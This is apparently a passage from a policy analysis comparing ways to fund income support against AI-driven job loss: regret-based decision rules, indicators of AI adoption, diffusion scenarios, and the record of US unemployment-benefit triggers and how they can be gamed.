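Choosing the policy with the smallest worst regret doesn't require weighting the scenarios. Regret is the gap between a policy's loss and the smallest loss available in the same scenario. The smallest losses in the three scenarios are 0, 1 and 2. The standing payment's losses exceed these by 4, 2 and 0, so its worst regret is 4. The transfer on a trigger has a worst regret of 1.

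The fourth approach is to keep options open, as the trigger does. The government spends a little to have the transfer ready (0.5 under slow growth) and decides later whether to pay the rest. This works well only if the trigger fires on time. If the money arrives late in a boom and the loss is 8 instead of 3, the transfer still has the lowest expected loss, but its worst regret is 6, compared with 4 for the standing payment, so a planner who minimises worst regret would switch to the standing payment.

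Acting on time therefore has an expected value of 0.7 percent of GDP (0.14 × 5), or about $210 billion for the US. Better statistics and faster payment systems would cost far less.

A government can also hedge. If it introduces half the standing payment now and half the transfer on a trigger that turns out to be late, and the losses are halfway between those of the two policies, they come to 2.25, 2 and 5. The worst regret is 3, lower than for either policy alone, but the expected loss rises to 2.52. Averaging the losses probably understates the benefit of hedging, because the first few hundred dollars a month go on rent and food and do more good than the next few hundred.

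### Indicators and their 2026 readings

Growth itself is a poor measure to base a trigger on because it gives little information about who is losing income. The main inputs to Korinek and colleagues' model are better candidates, since statisticians could track each of them. The table also includes investment, which is an output of the model.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|
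| Tasks AI can do | AI affects 14% of work | Late 2025 |
| Firms' use | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment | Late 2025 |
| Gain per task | AI lowers the cost of a task by 26–36% | Trials and company studies published in 2025 and 2026 |
| Share automated | About half of use in Claude's chat application and three quarters through its programming interface | 2025 |
| Re-employment time | 22% of unemployed people find a job each month | 2010–2019 |
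| Investment | Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025 | To 2025 |

The first five readings come from Korinek and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, so even their figures on tasks and firms' use were about nine months old. The investment reading, from the Government Office for Science, is easier to keep up to date because listed companies report capital spending every quarter, but it reflects what investors expect from AI rather than what AI has done.

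The re-employment figure is based on the oldest data. AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to measure how long they take to find work, so Korinek and colleagues had to infer it from the past. About one in seven people who found a job in 2010–2019 moved between office work and other occupations. The Morning Consult survey asked the public how long a worker displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation in 2030. The median answer was about eight months, compared with three for a normal job search.

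To judge whether it can afford a policy, a government should watch the first three indicators, which drive productivity. It should watch the share automated and re-employment time to judge whether people need help.

### Why the data will be unclear until about 2028

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues separate mostly after 2027. Putting the published settings into the model's formula for its S-shaped curves gives the share of work done with AI along the way:

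| Share of work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 30.0% |

In the extreme scenario, AI's share of work more than triples in the first year but is still below 5 percent. By the start of 2028, the gap between the modest and extreme scenarios is only about a fifth of its eventual size.

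The uncertainty in today's figures for AI use is as large as the early differences between scenarios. Korinek and colleagues set diffusion at 10 percent, because firms that have adopted AI use it for only some of their work. If diffusion were instead 32 percent, which is the share of employment in firms that use AI, AI would already do 4.5 percent of the work, as much as it does a year later in the extreme scenario.

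Changes in AI use are easier to measure than levels, because most survey errors recur when the same question is repeated and so largely cancel out in the comparison. Between mid-2026 and mid-2027, the use of AI for tasks it can do should grow by about a quarter in the modest scenario, a little over half in the substantial one and almost nine tenths in the extreme one. Surveys of firms could detect differences of that size, although one year of rapid adoption wouldn't prove that the next would be as fast.

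Waiting for certainty would take too long. With a lag of nine months, figures for the start of 2028 would come out that autumn. If a government then started building a new tax or benefit office, and the work took two years, the office would open in late 2030. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is already almost 12 percent at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues say that the picture may become clearer within a year or two, that nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios, and that preparing for disruption is prudent.

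The case for acting early is stronger for policies a government can undo. It can draft laws, test payment systems and improve its statistics now, and it loses little if growth stays slow. A permanent entitlement is hard to withdraw, so there is more reason to wait for evidence before creating one. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar distinction in its economic policy framework for the US, but it wants to expand investment accounts for citizens before disruption is visible, because the money needs years to grow. It also wants a small government unit to track AI's effects and flag the signals that should trigger a response.

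Strengthening an existing programme is often the cheapest way to prepare, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* applies this argument to unemployment insurance.

### How American triggers have worked

US unemployment insurance already has a trigger. When unemployment in a state is high, a programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks to the usual 26, and the federal and state governments each pay half, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. Bell, Hedin and colleagues, in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, set out the conditions:

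- In every state, 13 extra weeks begin when at least 5 percent of covered workers are claiming regular benefits, provided that this share is at least 120 percent of its average at the same time in the previous two years.
- A state may also adopt a 6 percent threshold with no comparison to earlier years.
- A state may also use the ordinary unemployment rate. It then adds 13 weeks at 6.5 percent and 20 weeks at 8 percent, provided that the rate is at least 110 percent of its level in either of the previous two years.

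The programme can start late. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) point out in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the national unemployment rate didn't reach 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the recession.

Extended unemployment benefits can also stop too soon. Since 1980, the claims measure has left out people who have used up their regular benefits and moved to an extension. In a long downturn, more people make that move, so the measure falls even if nobody finds a job. In Minnesota it fell to 4.80 percent in late 2020, just under the threshold, and extended benefits ended. Counting everyone on extensions would have given 7.41 percent. Bell and colleagues find that the same flaw ended extended benefits early in 33 states and territories during the pandemic, when more than 300,000 people were receiving them. Congress later passed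 an extension that covered some of those people.

The comparison with earlier years causes a different failure. California's extended benefits ended in May 2012, when unemployment was still 10.9 percent, because the rate was no longer high enough compared with previous years. Nearly 100,000 people stopped receiving payments. This flaw would matter more if AI displaced workers permanently. If unemployment rose to 10 percent and stayed there, extended benefits would end after about two years because unemployment in the comparison years would also be 10 percent.

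States also choose which triggers to adopt. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* finds that triggers based on the ordinary unemployment rate cover substantially more of the people who use up their regular benefits. But only ten states had adopted one before the pandemic.

Congress has repeatedly created temporary programmes to extend unemployment benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014) lists eleven amendments to the programme created in 2008. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 while legislators argued. In January 2014, the extra weeks of benefits available in some states fell from 67 to none.

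### Would better triggers do better than Congress?

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested 18 trigger designs on simulated workers' histories covering 2001 to 2015. Some used the economist Claudia Sahm's rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year.

Early triggers paid benefits when jobs were still fairly easy to find. State-level versions also gave false alarms, partly because early estimates of state unemployment are unreliable. Congress did better than the researchers expected, since its improvised extensions reached people in weaker labour markets than the automatic designs did for the same total cost. But the comparison leaves out the harm from lapses in benefits, and Congress may not act as well next time. Automatic triggers would cost almost no more than Congress has spent in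 past recessions. Gruber says in MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* that the triggers would also spare people the uncertainty of last-minute votes.

AEI, a conservative think tank, objects that the automatic triggers in one Senate proposal would have greatly expanded federal payments during the last two major downturns. The proposal would revive expansions like those of the pandemic, when state and federal benefits cost $900 billion. The cost of a trigger depends mostly on how generous the payments are once it takes effect.

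A recession usually raises unemployment quickly, but displacement by AI could be gradual. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year for ten years, it would go from 4 to 8 percent without ever setting off the Sahm rule. A trigger for AI therefore needs a threshold for the level of unemployment as well as one for the change. Unemployment also falls when people give up looking for work, so the plan in the Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would end benefits only if the share of people of prime working age with a job has also risen.

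Anthropic proposes three tiers of government response to AI, based on the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, the government would prepare with measures such as wage insurance and training grants. At about 10 percent, it would expand income support and could regulate how fast firms replace workers. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would consider new taxes and ways of sharing income.

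In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, the second tier would never begin, even though cognitive workers as a group lose pay. In the version of the extreme scenario where pay adjusts at once, unemployment is only 3.1 percent while cognitive workers earn 42 percent less. A trigger based on unemployment alone would miss one of the largest losses in the model. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, participation, underemployment and the labour share, but it keeps unemployment as the primary trigger. Anthropic sells AI, and under its plan governments would limit the pace of displacement only after severe damage. Adding a wage threshold to the unemployment threshold would detect both kinds of harm.

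Triggers also have to distinguish temporary shocks from lasting ones. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make matters worse in a lasting one, because they tie income more closely to employment. A review after a fixed period, perhaps two years, could require legislators to decide which kind they face, as long as payments continued until they decided.

### Can people game the triggers?

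Bell and colleagues report that several state legislatures passed and repealed laws on the ordinary unemployment trigger as federal funding became available and ended. An AI trigger could give companies a similar financial incentive. If a tax began when AI automated a certain share of work, AI developers would have a reason to classify automation as assistance. Much of the current data on tasks and automation comes from records of how people use one company's product.

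Official unemployment is much harder to manipulate. A tenth of a point in the US rate is about 170,000 people, and the government measures the rate by surveying households, so no company controls the answers. Company data can still serve as an early warning that doesn't automatically trigger payments or taxes.

Governments can also manipulate triggers. The 1980 change that stopped counting people on extensions made the programme less likely to pay. An independent statistical agency can protect the measurement, but it can't stop legislators from raising a threshold just before a trigger is due to fire, so a trigger mainly changes what happens if legislators do nothing.

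### Are the weights arbitrary?

Nobody has observed an advanced economy growing at more than 10 percent a year for several years because of AI, so any estimate of its probability is partly a guess. A planner can work out how much that estimate would have to change before a different policy became the best choice, instead of defending a single number.

In the worked example, if the chance of fast growth rises while slow and moderate growth stay in the same proportion to each other, the standing payment has the lowest expected loss only when fast growth is more than about 73 percent likely, or about 31 percent if the trigger is late. Doing nothing new is best only for someone who gives slow growth at least a two-thirds chance. People who disagree widely about AI could therefore support the same transfer.

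With weights closer to the economists' growth forecasts, say 49, 50 and 1 percent, the transfer on a trigger still has the lowest expected loss, at 0.78, compared with 1.09 for no new policy and 3.48 for the standing payment. But its advantage over no new policy is much smaller with these weights, so the case for it depends mainly on how it performs under moderate growth.

Some planners will want to give large losses more weight than a simple average does. They can square the losses before averaging them, so that a loss of 8 counts 64 times as much as a loss of 1. With the original weights, the late trigger still does best, but only narrowly, with an average squared loss of 9.5 against 11.0 for the standing payment.

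Minimising the worst regret requires no probability weights, but the result depends more on which scenarios are included. Suppose a planner adds a scenario of explosive growth, with losses of 30 for no new policy, 3 for the standing payment and 10 for a punctual trigger. The trigger's worst regret rises from 1 to 7, and the standing payment becomes the best choice, even if everyone puts the chance of explosive growth below one in a thousand. Planners who leave out probabilities, as the Government Office for Science does, therefore still have to judge which scenarios are worth preparing for.

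The losses are as open to dispute as the weights, but a government could improve its estimates of the losses sooner. It could simulate a surge in claims on its existing benefit systems, measure how many weeks late the money would arrive, and use the result in place of the invented figure of 8.
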